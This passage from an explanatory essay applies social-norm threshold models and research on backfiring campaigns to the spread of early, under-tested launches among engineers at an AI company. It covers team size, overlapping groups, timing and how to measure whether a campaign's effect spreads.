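Polling staff and publishing their private views is easier than either reform, and a poll led to change in most of the societies in the experiment by Andreoni and colleagues. The survey of norm-change research by Yanagizawa-Drott and co-authors (2026) treats mistaken beliefs about other people's views as a separate influence from personal values and material rewards. A poll can correct those beliefs, but it won't remove a bonus for fast releases. It will backfire if most of the team actually prefers to launch early, because the objectors will learn that they are outnumbered.

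### Changing the groups

A launch team's size affects how likely early launchers are to reach the threshold by chance. Suppose 20% of staff launch early and the company assigns people to teams at random. The third column of the table gives the chance that a team reaches a θ of 40%, and the last column gives the chance of reaching the threshold if two early launchers are enough at any team size.

| Team size | Early launchers needed at 40% | Chance of reaching 40% | Chance of at least two |
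|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 26% | 26% |
| 6 | 3 | 10% | 34% |
| 7 | 3 | 15% | 42% |
| 8 | 4 | 6% | 50% |
| 9 | 4 | 9% | 56% |
| 10 | 4 | 12% | 62% |

If the threshold is a share of the team, adding a sixth member cuts the risk by more than half, because the team then needs a third early launcher. A seventh member raises the risk again. If the threshold is a fixed number, every extra member makes the team more vulnerable. A company that enlarges its teams should therefore watch whether the larger ones tip with the same number of early launchers as the smaller ones did, which would mean that enlarging them was a mistake.

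Adding shared members requires similar care, because an overlap large enough to spread a safe practice between groups can also spread an unsafe one. In the twelve-person lab, having two people in both the launch and research groups would help if the company had just persuaded the launch group to wait, but would do harm if the launch group had begun to skip tests.

Harris and Topaz's model suggests spreading influence evenly among the members of a launch review. Suppose each member acts on an ordinary decision only when colleagues' combined influence reaches 0.8, and the least resistant member would approve an early launch at 0.5. If one senior colleague supplies the whole 0.8, that person alone can secure the approval. If four colleagues supply 0.2 each, it takes three of them, but ordinary decisions then need the support of all four. Harris and Topaz prove that some combinations of coordination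 and safety are impossible under any arrangement, because colleagues use the same influence to organise good work and to spread bad habits.

A company may have cheaper options than reorganising a review. In one example, a person needs 0.3 more units of resistance. Lowering the pressure on that person, perhaps by moving a deadline, costs $2 a unit, while weakening a colleague's influence costs $5 a unit. Lowering the pressure is therefore the better choice, at a total of $0.60 rather than $1.50. These prices are invented, but a company could make the same comparison for each member of a review.

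### Acting before the practice spreads

In Harris and Topaz's model, nobody gives up a harmful practice after starting it. If the first few people recruit nobody at the first step, the situation stays the same, so the practice never spreads. Prevention therefore needs to block only that step.

The twelve-person lab illustrates how much more work it takes to undo a practice once it has spread. When persons 1 and 2 have just begun launching early, persuading either of them to wait is enough, because the serving team is left with one early launcher out of five. If the practice has reached eight people, and each group keeps drawing its members back as long as at least two of its five launch early, the company must persuade at least six of the eight to wait. That leaves no more than one early launcher in the serving team and one in the launch group. If the company persuades only five, one group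 still has two early launchers, and the practice spreads to all eight again. Hysteresis makes this harder when the pressure that started the practice has already gone.

An effort to reverse an unsafe norm should reach most of a team at once, since engineers persuaded one at a time may slip back before the next one changes. Good times to intervene are when a team is new and has no habits yet, and after a serious failure. A compromise, such as allowing early releases only to a few trial customers, may make the change easier to accept, but it may also become permanent because it removes much of the reason to go further.

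Acting early also has drawbacks. Most behaviors that only a few people have adopted die out on their own, and a manager who treats each one as an emergency will lose people's patience. It makes more sense to concentrate on groups that are one adopter short of their threshold.

### Campaigns that backfire

Social influence can work against a campaign when people use a practice to distinguish themselves from another group. Efferson and colleagues describe a 1956 ban on female genital cutting in the Meru district of Kenya. A council of local male leaders imposed the ban, but many people saw its members as pawns of the colonial authorities. Thousands defied the ban over the next three years, and in many cases girls cut one another with razor blades. Defying the ban had become partly a way for people to assert their culture against an outside threat.

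Efferson and colleagues modelled people who usually copy their own group but sometimes do the opposite of what the other group does. As a simplified example, suppose product engineers follow their own majority 60% of the time and do the opposite of the safety team the other 40%. If everyone on the safety team waits for the tests, at most 60% of product engineers will wait, however persuasive the campaign is, and none will if most product engineers launch early to begin with. A campaign that product engineers lead themselves, without presenting waiting as the safety team's cause, might avoid this reaction. Support from senior leaders can also help or hurt the campaign, depending on whether staff think it is sincere.

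Ordinary differences between people can make a campaign fail even if it provokes no backlash. In simulations by Efferson and colleagues, the further change a campaign set off usually depended more on people's initial preferences than on the campaign's size or targets. When most people were strongly resistant, almost no further change followed, even though everyone had some wish to conform.

Before intervening, a company can look for signs that engineers follow their colleagues' example. If some engineers have long waited to launch while others working beside them launched early, that example probably isn't strong enough to spread either practice. If nearly everyone launches early, the company should ask whether they would still do so if all their colleagues waited. People who would switch may be following one another, and a campaign could get them to switch together. Those who would still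 launch early have another reason, such as a bonus, which the company has to deal with directly.

In *Activating cultural evolution for good when people differ from each other*, Efferson, Vogt and von Flüe distinguish a campaign's direct effect on the people it reaches from its indirect effect on those who observe them. A company could measure both by choosing at random which teams to approach, then tracking those teams and the teams that share members with them. If only the approached teams start waiting for their tests before launching, the campaign's effect isn't spreading and the company will have to approach every team. If the neighbouring teams begin to launch early more often than similar teams elsewhere, the company should stop the campaign and find out whom those teams are reacting against.
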